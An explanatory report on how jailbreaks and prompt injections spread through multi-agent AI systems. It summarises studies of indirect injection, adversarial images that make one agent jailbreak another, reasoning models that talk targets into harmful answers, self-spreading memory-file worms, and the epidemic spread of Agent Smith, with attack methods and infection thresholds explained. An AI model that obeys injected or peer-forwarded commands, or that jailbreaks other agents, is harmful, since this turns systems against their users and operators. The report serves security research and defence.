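# How jailbreaks spread between AI agents, and how the spread can be contained

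## What a jailbreak is and how one agent can reach another

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce what its safety training should make it refuse. In the early years of public chatbots, a jailbreak involved one person and one model. Developers have since begun to connect models so that one model's output becomes another's input. An attacker who controls one model may then be able to reach the others through it. Almost all research on how such attacks spread and how to stop them dates from February 2024 or later.

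An *agent* is a language model that acts over several steps, with memory, tools or contact with other agents. A chatbot that answers a single question is not an agent, but a developer can turn the same model into one by running it in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a page or running a command. An ordinary program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then proposes the next action. Several agents that exchange messages, or that share files, memory or tools, make up a *multi-agent system*. A *vision-language agent* is one whose model takes images as well as text (many papers write "MLLM agent", for multimodal large language model). Most agents also have a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before everything else the model reads. The developer or operator usually writes it, and developers train models to give it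 more weight than anything that follows.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, traces the word "jailbreak" to smartphones, where it means removing the maker's restrictions. In *prompt injection*, by contrast, an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user or operator. People confuse the two terms often enough that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote a post insisting that they differ.

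In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets an assistant to provide something its developer wanted nobody to get. For example, an assistant might refuse to tell a user how to make a poison gas, then answer when the user rewrites the request as a scene in a play. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page whose owner has hidden an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the user's address book to a stranger. If the assistant sends the address book, the owner has carried out a prompt injection, even though sending it would be innocent if the user had asked for it.

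The owner of the page can also combine the two by hiding a jailbreak in the text about sheds. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that this worked on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. The paper introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks that arrive through content a system retrieves. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but the model followed the prompt when it was in a page Bing Chat was reading. The filter seemed to check the conversation but not the page, although Greshake and colleagues could only observe the system from outside.

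*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from injections by what the attacker wants, which is prohibited content in a jailbreak and control over what the agent does for somebody else in an injection. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, separate the attacker's objective from the route the attack takes (a user's prompt, a retrieved page, a stored memory, a tool's output, a message from another agent), and count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy of the model or the agent. By that rule, the theft of the address book is only an injection, unless the operator had forbidden the assistant to send contacts to strangers, in which case it is also a jailbreak. The rule is useful because work on spread between agents covers both kinds of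 attack, often under one name, and a model that has become good at refusing to give poison-gas recipes may still be bad at ignoring instructions from strangers.

### Four routes through a small team

A company might run a team of three agents, one that reads web pages, one that plans, and one that writes and runs code. When someone asks for a script that converts old invoices to a new format, the reading agent looks up the documentation, the planner divides the job into steps, and the coding agent does them. An outsider can put text in front of the reading agent by publishing a web page, but cannot contact the coding agent, which is the one worth controlling because it can run commands on the company's machine.

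*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about larger organisations of agents. Only a small fraction of the agents interact with the outside world, and the ones deeper inside may have more permissions, so an attacker who wants to influence those needs an attack that can spread between agents. The text or image that carries the attack from one agent to the next is the *payload*. An *infected agent* carries the payload and can pass it on, and each passage to a new agent is a *hop*. The *topology* is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. If the reading agent can write only to the planner, a payload that travels by message needs two hops to get from the reading agent to the coding agent, but it needs only one if all three can write to each other.

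Direct messages are the most obvious of the four routes. The reading agent sends the planner a summary of the documentation, and that summary becomes part of the planner's input. The summary may leave out the hidden sentence, in which case the attack ends there without anyone noticing it.

A jailbreak can also spread through shared or retrieved memory, after a delay. Many systems store notes and documents, search them for passages that resemble the current task, and paste the best matches into the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the reading agent saves the page to the store, a search may give the planner the hidden sentence a week later, even though no agent has sent it anything. Such stores usually keep exact copies of text and images. Papadopoulos and colleagues observe that in the self-copying attacks earlier researchers built on these stores, "the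 architecture does the copying", and no agent has to be persuaded to copy the attack.

The clearest case of files going straight into the system prompt is OpenClaw, an open-source program for running an agent on one's own computer. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw keeps the agent's personality in one text file and its working rules in another, with further files for memories and third-party add-ons, and loads them all into the system prompt at the start of every session. It trusts all the files equally and does not check whether anyone has altered them. The agent can also write to these files, so a stranger's remark in a chat can be saved there and loaded as one of the agent's own standing instructions in every later session.

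The last route is a shared workspace, a folder that several agents read and write. The planner leaves a file of notes next to the code, and the coding agent opens it as part of its normal work. One team often has several of these routes at once, so an operator who inspects only the messages leaves the others open. The six coding agents in the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues could send each other private messages, kept a memory file, and worked in one common set of files. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) treats persistent workspaces, files loaded into the model's input, and shared message channels as the features that set current agent platforms apart from older applications, which answered one request at a time and kept nothing afterward.

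### Why a message from a peer carries weight

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's request, web pages, colleagues' messages and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text, with labels marking where each part begins. Early models followed instructions wherever they appeared in that text. Developers then trained models to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt above the user and the user above tool outputs. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes how attackers have adapted by writing text that poses as a message from a higher-ranked source, so that the model gives their instructions higher priority.

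The fact that this works suggests that models do not rely on the labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels (system, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer and tool output) and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label itself. They then gave the models text written in the style of a user but labelled as tool output, as when an agent reads a command on a web page. In all four models, the classifier put the probability of user text at 76 to 88 per cent and that of tool output at no more than 20 per cent. It should have reported tool output almost every time if the label determined how the models represented the text.

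Agents were also more likely to obey commands that they misread as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the commands that registered least as user text succeeded 2 per cent of the time, and those that registered most succeeded 70 per cent of the time. In a similar test on current models, a standard injection succeeded 0 to 2 per cent of the time on all but one model, where the rate was 26 per cent. The rates rose to between 56 and 70 per cent only when Ye and colleagues added text in the style of the model's own reasoning. They attribute this to models having memorised what familiar attacks look like, so that an unfamiliar one still gets through.

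Ye and colleagues worked with users' messages and web pages, so applying their result to messages from other agents is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. None of the five labels means "another agent", so whoever builds a team of agents has to deliver a peer's message under one of them. A message delivered as user text has a user's authority by design. One delivered as tool output is still likely to read like a user's request, because agents send each other requests. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view of the underlying weakness. In its post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes that current models do not enforce a security boundary inside a prompt.

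There is also some direct evidence about peers. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models from mid-2025 a command that would install malicious software, and varied only how the command reached them. Seventeen models ran it when it came from the user, and 15 ran it when it was hidden in a document. When one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent with access to a terminal, the second agent ran it whichever of the 18 models was used. Three of these models had refused the command when it was in a document, and one of those three had also refused it from the user.

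The finding that all 18 models were vulnerable is weaker than it sounds, because Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the command once in up to 18 tries. The second agent's only task was to carry out what the first one sent, so it may have been obeying its operator more than trusting its peer. The first agent also forwarded the command without the persuasive text that surrounded it in the document, so the second agent saw less that looked like an attack. Under any of these explanations, people who build such systems should know that a model that refuses a command from a user or a document may still run it when another agent passes it on.

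### Harmful text, harmful action, onward transmission

Suppose the hidden sentence has reached the planner. The planner may then write something harmful, such as abuse in its report. It may do something harmful, such as deleting the company's invoices. Or it may pass the payload on to the coding agent. Researchers have called each of these a successful attack on a multi-agent system, though they are quite different findings.

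Mia and colleagues found that a defence can clean up an agent's final answer while its plans, memory and tool use remain unsafe, so a study based only on final answers may wrongly report that the agent is safe. Harmful text or actions alone do not make an attack spread. If the agent that reads the payload can write to two others, and the payload makes those two misbehave without repeating it, the attack stops there, however bad the misbehaviour is. To spread beyond the first agent's own contacts, the payload has to make each new agent send it out again in a form that still works on the next reader.

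This condition is hard to meet, and it gets harder as the chain of agents gets longer. If each agent passes the payload on eight times out of ten, the chance that it survives five hops is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. Models paraphrase what they read, which makes the attack harder on any route where a model has to retype the payload. This problem doesn't arise when the payload travels through a store or file that keeps an exact copy.

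Studies mean different things by "infected". Zhang and colleagues count an agent as infected only if the payload is in its core configuration file, the payload runs by itself when a new session starts, and the agent sends all of it to others during ordinary work. Papadopoulos and colleagues look at what the agent has written in its memory file by the end, which shows whether it has taken up an idea but not whether it would pass it on. Lupinacci and colleagues measured a harmful action one step away from the poisoned document, so their result of 18 out of 18 is no evidence that the command would have spread further.

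### What researchers knew at the end of 2023

By then the parts of a spreading attack were mostly known. Greshake and colleagues had described how injected prompts could act as computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. They built a mock email assistant on GPT-4 that could read mail, look up contacts and send messages. An email with hidden instructions made it forward the same instructions to the people in the address book. In another demonstration, an assistant saved part of an injection in its long-term memory. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation, which put it back under the attacker's control. These were single examples with prepared content, and Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates. They did note that the prompts were easy to write and that the first draft often worked.

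Researchers showed in 2023 that *adversarial images* could jailbreak models that take visual input, according to *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models*. An attacker makes such an image by changing a picture slightly, through optimisation, so that a model responds in a way the attacker chose. An attacker can also divide a harmful request between a picture and its caption so that each half looks harmless. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, lists both methods. Greshake and colleagues had also tried images, but they had no access to the version of GPT-4 that accepted them, and had only "some success" with smaller models. A 2023 method called PAIR removed the need for a person to write the jailbreak by rewriting a prompt automatically until it worked on the target model, often in fewer than twenty queries.

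All of this work targeted a single model, except for the forwarded email. Greshake and colleagues left the "lateral spreading of injections across agents" for future research. The first attack by one vision-language agent on another followed in February 2024.

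## February 2024: a vision-language agent that writes jailbreak prompts for its peers

*The Wolf Within* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which one agent, the "wolf", writes a jailbreak for another, the "sheep". The attacker gives the wolf a slightly altered picture and an ordinary question about it. The wolf writes a string of text instead of describing the picture. The sheep then receives the text and the altered picture, and produces harmful content such as dangerous instructions.

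In the invoice team, the reading agent could be the wolf. It would come across the picture on a web page and forward it to the planner with a message, so the attacker would never have to contact the planner. Language models had already written jailbreaks for other models in PAIR, the 2023 method that rewrites a prompt until it works. But a PAIR user runs the writing model and tells it what to do, while the wolf is somebody else's agent with a normal job and does the attacker's work only because of the picture.

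### How the attacker finds the picture

A program searches for the right changes to the pixels. It starts with an ordinary photograph, a harmless question and a target answer, the harmful text the attacker wants from the sheep. The program adds noise to the photograph and gives it to the wolf with the question. It then passes the wolf's text and the noisy photograph to the sheep, and measures how far the sheep's answer is from the target. It adjusts the noise to bring the answer closer and repeats the process.

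In symbols, let x be the photograph, n the noise and q the question. The wolf writes W(q, x + n), and the sheep answers S(W(q, x + n), x + n). The program looks for the noise that brings this answer closest to the target while keeping x + n within a fixed distance of x, so that the picture still looks normal. The noise appears twice because it reaches the sheep through the wolf's text and also through the picture itself. (Two of the formulas that Tan and colleagues print leave out the text, but their diagram of the attack includes it.)

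The measure of distance is the *cross-entropy*. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and gives every candidate a probability. For each word of the target answer, the program takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the sheep gave it, and adds up the results. A probability close to 1 adds almost nothing to the total, while a probability of one in a thousand adds about 7. A low total means that the sheep is likely to write the target answer.

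The photograph consists of more than a hundred thousand colour values, too many to test changes one by one. But a single long calculation leads from these values to the cross-entropy, so calculus can show how raising each value slightly would change the cross-entropy. Together, these rates of change form the *gradient*. Tan and colleagues use *projected gradient descent*, a standard way of making adversarial images, which moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy. If a step takes a value too far from the original photograph, the program sets it back to the nearest permitted value, which is the "projection". The program then recalculates the gradient for the new picture and takes the next step.

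Computing the gradient requires *white-box* access to both the wolf and the sheep, meaning access to their internal weights. Tan and colleagues consider such access plausible because anyone can download models such as LLaVA and PandaGPT, and because a closed model's weights may leak.

This method runs into a problem because the wolf picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. A small change to the picture may raise a word's probability from 30 to 31 per cent, but the word the wolf writes will usually stay the same, and when it does change, it changes all at once. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the program can't use it to work out which way to adjust the pixels.

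The *Gumbel trick* gets around this. For every candidate word, the program draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the word's probability, and picks the word with the highest total. Each word has the same chance as before, but the randomness now comes from numbers that do not depend on the picture. The usual next step is to replace the winning word with a weighted mixture of all the words, in which the winner has most of the weight. A small change in the picture shifts the mixture slightly, so the program can trace the sheep's error back through the wolf's words to the pixels.

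This search accepts any string that moves the sheep towards the target, whether or not a person could understand it. The wolf's prompts in the examples that Tan and colleagues print are unreadable.

### What the tests found

Tan and colleagues tested two open models, LLaVA with pictures and PandaGPT with sound. For PandaGPT, the program added its noise to a recording instead of a photograph. The opening question was always a request to describe the picture or sound. The target answers came from 14 categories of content that OpenAI prohibits, including malware, harm to children and the unauthorised practice of law. Tan and colleagues judged by hand whether an attempt had succeeded, and their paper gives no scoring rules.

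The attack success rate across the 14 categories averaged about 93 per cent with LLaVA and 31 per cent with PandaGPT. With LLaVA, it was between 82 and 100 per cent in every category and reached 100 per cent in four, including economic harm. With PandaGPT, it ranged from 0 per cent, for economic harm and privacy violations, to 76 per cent for physical harm.

The results table gives the number of trials as 18, but every percentage in it is a multiple of one seventeenth (88.24 per cent, for example, is 15 out of 17), so each category probably had 17 attempts. One attempt therefore changes a rate by about 6 points, and a true rate of 84 per cent would still produce 17 out of 17 about one time in twenty. The differences between LLaVA's categories therefore mean little. The difference between the two models is too large to be chance, but it could be due to either the model or the medium, because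 LLaVA worked with pictures and PandaGPT with sound.

Tan and colleagues also set both models to choose the most probable word almost every time. The wolf would then write nearly the same prompt on every run, so the results do not show how well the attack works at ordinary settings, where the wolf's wording would vary.

### How much the wolf contributes

The biggest gap in the experiment is that the sheep always receives the altered picture as well as the wolf's text. Researchers already knew in 2023 that an adversarial image can jailbreak a model by itself, so the picture may cause most of the jailbreaks here too, with the wolf's text adding little. Tan and colleagues report no test of the wolf's text with a clean picture, or of the altered picture with an ordinary question, which would have separated the two effects. They defend the design by arguing that, in some systems, a controlling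 agent assigns tasks to subordinates and could forward its picture with them. This is a fair defence of the attack's realism, but it does not show that the wolf's prompt matters.

Later results on LLaVA suggest that the missing comparison could have changed the interpretation of the results a lot. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tested a newer version of LLaVA on two standard sets of harmful requests. Without any attack, it complied with 80 per cent of the requests in one set and 21 per cent in the other. On the second set, the text part of their attack raised the rate to 91 per cent without an adversarial image, and adding the image raised it to 93 per cent. Their text was readable and their model was newer, so the numbers don't apply directly to the wolf. But they show that text alone can account for nearly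 all of an attack's success on a model of this family, and that LLaVA's safety training was weak.

The experiment also stops after one step. Tan and colleagues write that the wolf "infects" the sheep, by which they mean that the sheep produces harmful content. They did not test whether the sheep could go on to jailbreak a third agent. The search only rewards a harmful answer from the sheep, not one that would work on the next reader. The sheep could forward the picture and the wolf's text unchanged, and a third agent running the same model might then react in the same way, but this is speculation. (Agent Smith, an attack from the same month, was designed to spread an adversarial image through a large population of agents.)

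Tan and colleagues do say that the text and picture "sometimes" jailbreak agents that played no part in the search, but they give only examples and no success rate. In these examples, one generic prompt from the wolf works with several different altered pictures and sounds, which if anything suggests that the pictures and sounds matter more than the prompt.

*The Wolf Within* does not test any defence either, though the prompts' unreadability makes one possible. A filter that looks for harmful content in the messages between agents would probably miss these prompts, because they contain nothing recognisably harmful. But agents normally write to each other in ordinary language, so gibberish stands out to a person and to a program that scores how improbable a text is. An attacker who expected such a program would have to search for a prompt that also reads normally, which is harder, and the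 paper does not show that this search would succeed.

### Whether adversarial images work on other models

An attacker who cannot get the weights of a team's models has to make the image on an open model and hope that it *transfers*, meaning that it also works on the closed ones. Images that fool one image classifier often fool others, and text jailbreaks made on open models had worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, so it seemed likely that image jailbreaks would transfer too.

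Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to transfer image jailbreaks between more than 40 open models and mostly failed. Every image jailbroke the model it was made on but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision component or underlying language model. When they searched for single images that worked on eight models at once, each image they found jailbroke all eight but none of the others.

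The search took about as many steps for eight models as for one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this is because there are so many possible images, roughly 10 to the power of 2,000,000 at the size they used, compared with at most 10 to the power of 100 for a typical text jailbreak. With so many images available, a search can easily find one that works on the models it targets, but there is no reason why that image should work on any others.

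Images did transfer between close relatives. Some of the models started out identical and differed only in extra training data. An image made on one of these raised the others' score for harmful and useful answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 88 per cent on the model it was made on. Images made on eight close relatives of a target raised its score nearly to the maximum. However, training a single model further undid most of the effect. After two more passes through the same training data, its score under attack fell from about 88 to about 40 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent without an attack.

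*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. All language models receive text in the same form, as words. In the common type of vision-language model, however, a vision component turns the picture into long lists of numbers, and a connecting component translates these into the language model's internal format. Each model learns its own translation. An adversarial image is therefore more like direct tampering with the language model's internal state than an unusual message, and tampering designed for one model's format is meaningless in another's.

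Gupta and colleagues make the argument precise with two simple networks that always give the same output for the same input, but whose internal coordinates differ by a random rotation. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. A change to the first network's internal state, copied to the second, is as likely to help as to harm, and the average size of its effect shrinks as the square root of 2/(πH), where H is the number of internal dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a small language model, about 1 per cent of the effect would survive. Real models differ by more than a rotation, as they acknowledge, but their experimental results are consistent with the argument. Text jailbreaks made on two vision-language models were tried on 14 others, and worked up to 100 per cent of the time on some but never on others. Attacks on the internal state transferred well only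 between models whose internal formats were very similar, such as versions of one model with different further training.

A team of agents is easier to attack when the operator runs every agent on the same model, because the image does not have to transfer to another model. Tan and colleagues tested only this case. They used only LLaVA for pictures and only PandaGPT for sound, so the wolf and the sheep in each test must have run the same model. The evidence from 2024 suggests that an operator could have blocked most attacks of this kind by giving neighbouring agents unrelated models.

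That protection has become weaker. Cui and colleagues made a single image on one open model and tried it on five others. The average success rate was 71 per cent on one set of requests, compared with 41 per cent without an attack, and 52 per cent on another, compared with 6 per cent. An earlier method succeeded 98 per cent of the time on the model it was made for, but only 20 per cent of the time on the other five with the first set of requests, which is lower than the rate without an attack. Cui and colleagues got better transfer by restricting the search so that it could not exploit the peculiarities of one model, much as Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended. The resulting image contains patterns that look like text, which fits the explanation of Gupta and colleagues, since many models have learned to read letters in pictures. On three small commercial models, the average success rate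 rose less, from 20 per cent to 32 per cent.

In the newest test, *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a small open model to make images that succeeded, on average, 42 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An older method, which writes the harmful request into the picture as text, succeeded 17 and 20 per cent of the time respectively. The new images also worked on two other open models, 70 and 79 per cent of the time. The paper reports that they still work after resizing and compression, which many platforms apply to any picture a user sends.

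These rates probably overstate the danger from an attacker who knows nothing about the target, because the method assumes that the attacker has a collection of jailbreak images and knows how the target responded to them. The average also includes categories such as legal opinions and financial advice. Cui and colleagues left these out of one of their test sets because models differ on whether such answers are harmful, which can inflate the success rate. The success rate against GPT-5.6 was above its average in both categories, at 56 and 60 per cent. Even so, it is no longer true that image jailbreaks hardly ever transfer to unrelated models.

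A successful jailbreak is not quite the right measure for the wolf, though, because the wolf receives a harmless question and has to write something specific that the attacker has chosen. It is easier to make a model misidentify what is in a picture. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Liu and Lao (2026) tested the harder task in *VisInject*. They asked four open models harmless questions about ordinary pictures and pictures altered to make the model write a chosen phrase. Of 6,615 pairs of answers, 66 per cent differed noticeably, but only 50 pairs (0.8 per cent) contained anything related to the phrase, and only two contained the phrase itself.

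Part of the reason is their method, which hides the phrase in one image and then transfers the effect to an ordinary photograph. Liu and Lao note that the second step erases some of the message. A search aimed directly at one wolf and one sheep should do better, as it did for Tan and colleagues. But when adversarial images are reported to "succeed" in most cases, it is worth checking whether they delivered the attacker's message or only confused the model, because an image that only confuses the wolf will not make it write a working prompt.

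### Jailbreaks in plain language

An agent can also jailbreak another by talking to it. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, tested this with four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They used a system prompt to instruct each one to get a particular piece of harmful information out of a target model. The attacker then planned and held a ten-turn conversation without human help, and the target could not see the attacker's planning. The test used nine targets and 70 harmful requests in areas such as cybercrime, poisons and weapons.

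Three language models scored every reply for harm from 0 to 5. Two of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker. Hagendorff and colleagues counted only the top score as a success, which required instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. They report an overall success rate of 97 per cent, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. A single attempt against a single model was much less likely to work. In cybercrime, where the attackers did best, 8 per cent of the targets' individual replies reached the top score.

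The results for individual target models are more useful. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to only 3 per cent of the requests, o4-mini to 34 per cent, GPT-4o to 61 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 to 90 per cent. These figures are also generous to the attackers, because a request counts if any of the four attackers got such an answer. Hagendorff and colleagues also put the same requests to the targets directly, a check that *The Wolf Within* lacks. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of top-scoring answers, at 4 per cent, so the conversations clearly made the difference.

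The attackers varied almost as much as the targets. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90 per cent of the requests with at least one target, while Qwen3 succeeded on only 13 per cent. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or got confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. After a success, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised what it had done and refused to continue. Anyone who wants to use someone else's agent for jailbreaking therefore has to deal with the safety training of both models, though this was no great obstacle for three of the four attackers.

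The conversations relied on flattery, supposed research purposes and hypothetical scenarios, mostly as the system prompt had suggested. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that filters for improbable text easily catch the meaningless strings that automated searches often produce. Such filters would miss a polite conversation about a research project. A defender would have to judge where the conversation is leading, since a single message may look harmless. Because the attack is ordinary text, it also needs no access to model weights and avoids the problem of images that work on only one model.

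The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and the success rates are weak evidence about current ones. However, writing readable jailbreaks does not seem to require a large model. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that now also covers later work, describes models with about a billion parameters that researchers trained to find inputs that produce a chosen behaviour. These models jailbroke much larger ones, using strategies that people can understand.

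Hagendorff and colleagues put their instructions in the attackers' system prompts. They did not test whether a web page or a message could make a working agent attack other agents, or whether a jailbroken target would then attack others. An outsider would first have to get equivalent instructions into the agent. On a platform such as OpenClaw, where the agent can edit files that are loaded into its system prompt, the outsider might only need to get the agent to save the instructions once.

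## February 2024: an adversarial image that spreads like an epidemic

The attack in *The Wolf Within* stopped after one hop. In the same month, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described an adversarial image that agents keep passing to each other without further help from the attacker. The attacker puts the image in one agent's memory. That agent sends it to others in ordinary conversation, and they store it and send it on. After about 30 rounds, nearly every agent produces a harmful sentence chosen by the attacker. Gu and colleagues also derived an equation for the spread, which has the same form as a standard epidemic model and gives a condition under which the image dies out.

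### How the image travels

Each agent in the simulation has a vision-language model, a record of its last three exchanges, an album of ten pictures, and a search program that picks pictures from the album. Gu and colleagues gave every agent a character to play, such as a snooty mouse who likes music, and filled its album with random pictures of things like toasters and garden benches.

In every round, the simulation randomly divides the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs them off. The questioner writes a short plan about which picture to discuss. The search program compares this plan with each picture in the questioner's album and picks the closest match. It uses CLIP, a public pair of models that turn texts and pictures into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. The questioner then writes a question about the picture and sends both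 to the answerer, which replies. Both agents keep a record of the exchange, but only the answerer adds the picture to its album. If the album is full, the oldest picture is deleted.

A picture therefore moves only from questioner to answerer, and the answerer gets an exact copy that no model has had to retype.

### What the image has to do

A perfect image would meet three conditions, whichever agents were talking and whatever they had said before:

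- If the image is in the questioner's album, the search program picks it, whatever the plan.
- When the questioner sees the image, it asks a harmful question that the attacker has chosen.
- When the answerer receives the image and that question, it gives a harmful answer that the attacker has chosen.

Only the first condition is necessary for the image to spread. The other two make the agents misbehave.

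The attacker finds the image with a gradient-based program much like the one Tan and colleagues used. Because the image has to work in conversations that have not happened yet, Gu and colleagues ran 64 agents without an attack and used 512 of their exchanges as samples. The program searched for an image that closely matched the plans in these samples and made agents likely to produce the harmful text, both as a question and as an answer. In some versions the program could change only a border six or eight pixels wide, while in others it could change the whole picture, but each colour value by no more than 8 or 16 steps out of 255.

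For simplicity, the question and the answer were the same sentence. Gu and colleagues took these sentences from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful text, and left out those that made the model misbehave without an attack (28 of 574 for the model they mainly used). They counted an agent as infected in a given round only if it produced the chosen sentence word for word.

### The equation and its threshold

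Agents that have the image in their albums are carriers, and c is the share of all agents that are carriers. The transmission rate β is the chance that a carrier asking a question passes the image to an answerer that does not have it. The recovery rate γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round.

A new carrier appears only when a carrier questions a clean agent. With random pairing, this is true of a share c(1 − c) of the pairs, and in a share β of those the image gets across. There are half as many pairs as agents, so each round adds βc(1 − c)/2 to the share of carriers. Recovery removes γc. The change in c is therefore

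dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The share of carriers stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at c = 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the share settles at 75 per cent from any starting value above zero. If carriers produce the harmful sentence 95 per cent of the time, about 71 per cent of agents are visibly infected.

If β is no more than 2γ, there is no such plateau and the image dies out. When almost every agent is clean, a carrier infects β/2 agents per round and keeps the image for about 1/γ rounds, so it infects about β/(2γ) agents in total. Epidemiologists call this the *basic reproduction number*, R0. It is 4 when β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, but 0.8 when β = 0.4 and γ = 0.25. In the second case, carriers infect too few agents to replace themselves, so the image dies out.

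Gu and colleagues say that a defence has to achieve β ≤ 2γ, but they leave the design of such a defence to others. A defence that only just met this condition would work slowly. In the example with R0 = 0.8, the number of carriers halves only about every 14 rounds once few are left. If β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, exactly on the threshold, an infection that starts with half the agents takes 40 rounds to fall to 10 per cent and 490 to fall to 1 per cent.

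Above the threshold, the time the image needs to get from one carrier to a share c of N agents is

T = 2/(β − 2γ) × [ln N + ln(c(β − 2γ)/(β − 2γ − cβ))]

Infection time grows only with the logarithm of the population's size, so a much larger population takes only a little longer to infect. With β = 1 and γ = 0, a billion agents take 2 × ln 1,000, or about 14, more rounds than a million. The equation slightly underestimates the time because it treats growth as continuous. In actual rounds, half the carriers ask a question and each infects one agent, so their number grows by 50 per cent per round, and a thousandfold increase takes about 17 rounds. An attacker who jailbroke one agent per round would need a billion rounds to infect a billion agents.

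Gu and colleagues checked the equation against a simulation of 16,384 agents, and the curves matched. They set β and γ themselves, though, so the match confirms the algebra but doesn't test the assumption that real agents have constant rates.

### What happened with real models

The main experiments used 256 agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, and began with the image in one agent's album. Gu and colleagues tested four versions of the image with two sets of instructions, one producing short, similar exchanges and the other longer, more varied ones. Averaged over five harmful sentences, between 81 and 91 per cent of the agents were currently infected by round 16, and at least 98 per cent by round 24. In a separate set of runs, one of these settings reached only 78 per cent by round 16. If the equation is applied one round at a time, a perfect image that no agent ever lost would reach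 about 83 per cent by round 16. The real image seems to have spread about as fast as the pairing allowed, with some luck in the early rounds, when there were few carriers.

The attack also worked on a larger version of LLaVA-1.5 and on InstructBLIP, another open model from 2023. In one test, the image was meant to make agents write a command formatted as a tool call, and almost all of them did so before round 24. The tool was a placeholder that only printed a message, so the test shows that the image can make agents write a harmful command, but the damage would depend on the tools they have.

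Two simpler attacks infected no agents. One was a picture with written instructions telling the agent to select the picture and repeat the harmful sentence. The other was a fake chat record planted in an agent's history. Neither could jailbreak even the agent that the attacker started with, so the result is little evidence of how far a text payload can spread once it works on one agent. Other researchers did get text to spread later that year.

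Two other groups have rerun the attack as a baseline for their own defences, and in both reruns the image eventually reached nearly every agent. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) started with four infected agents out of 128, and without a defence every agent had been infected at least once by round 16. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also used 128 agents and found a slower spread, with 34 to 63 per cent currently infected at round 16, although the peak was still 99 to 100 per cent. The *Cowpox* round-16 figures need some caution because, in two of the four settings, the share of agents currently infected is higher than the share that had ever been infected, which is impossible.

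### The run with a million agents

The million-agent run in *Agent Smith* began with the adversarial image in 1,024 albums, one for every 1,024 agents. The paper's title refers to a single image jailbreaking a million agents, and the caption of its opening figure describes an attacker who infects one randomly selected agent. Gu and colleagues explain in the text that they started with more infected agents to save computing time. Even so, 32 rounds took eight data-centre GPUs nearly a month.

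About 96 per cent of the agents were infected at round 22. Runs with about 16,000 and 131,000 agents, starting with the same proportion of infected agents, gave 95 and 96 per cent. This is good evidence that the spread depends on the share of carriers rather than their number, as the equation assumes. These results do not directly test the claim about a single starting agent. Starting from one agent, the image would need roughly 14 to 17 more rounds to reach the share at which this run began.

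A single carrier can also lose the image before passing it on, a risk that disappears with a thousand carriers. The equation leaves out chance. With chance added, about one in six infections that start from a single agent would die out when β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. The risk is small for the much stronger images in these experiments, and an attacker who fails can try again.

### Why the album matters

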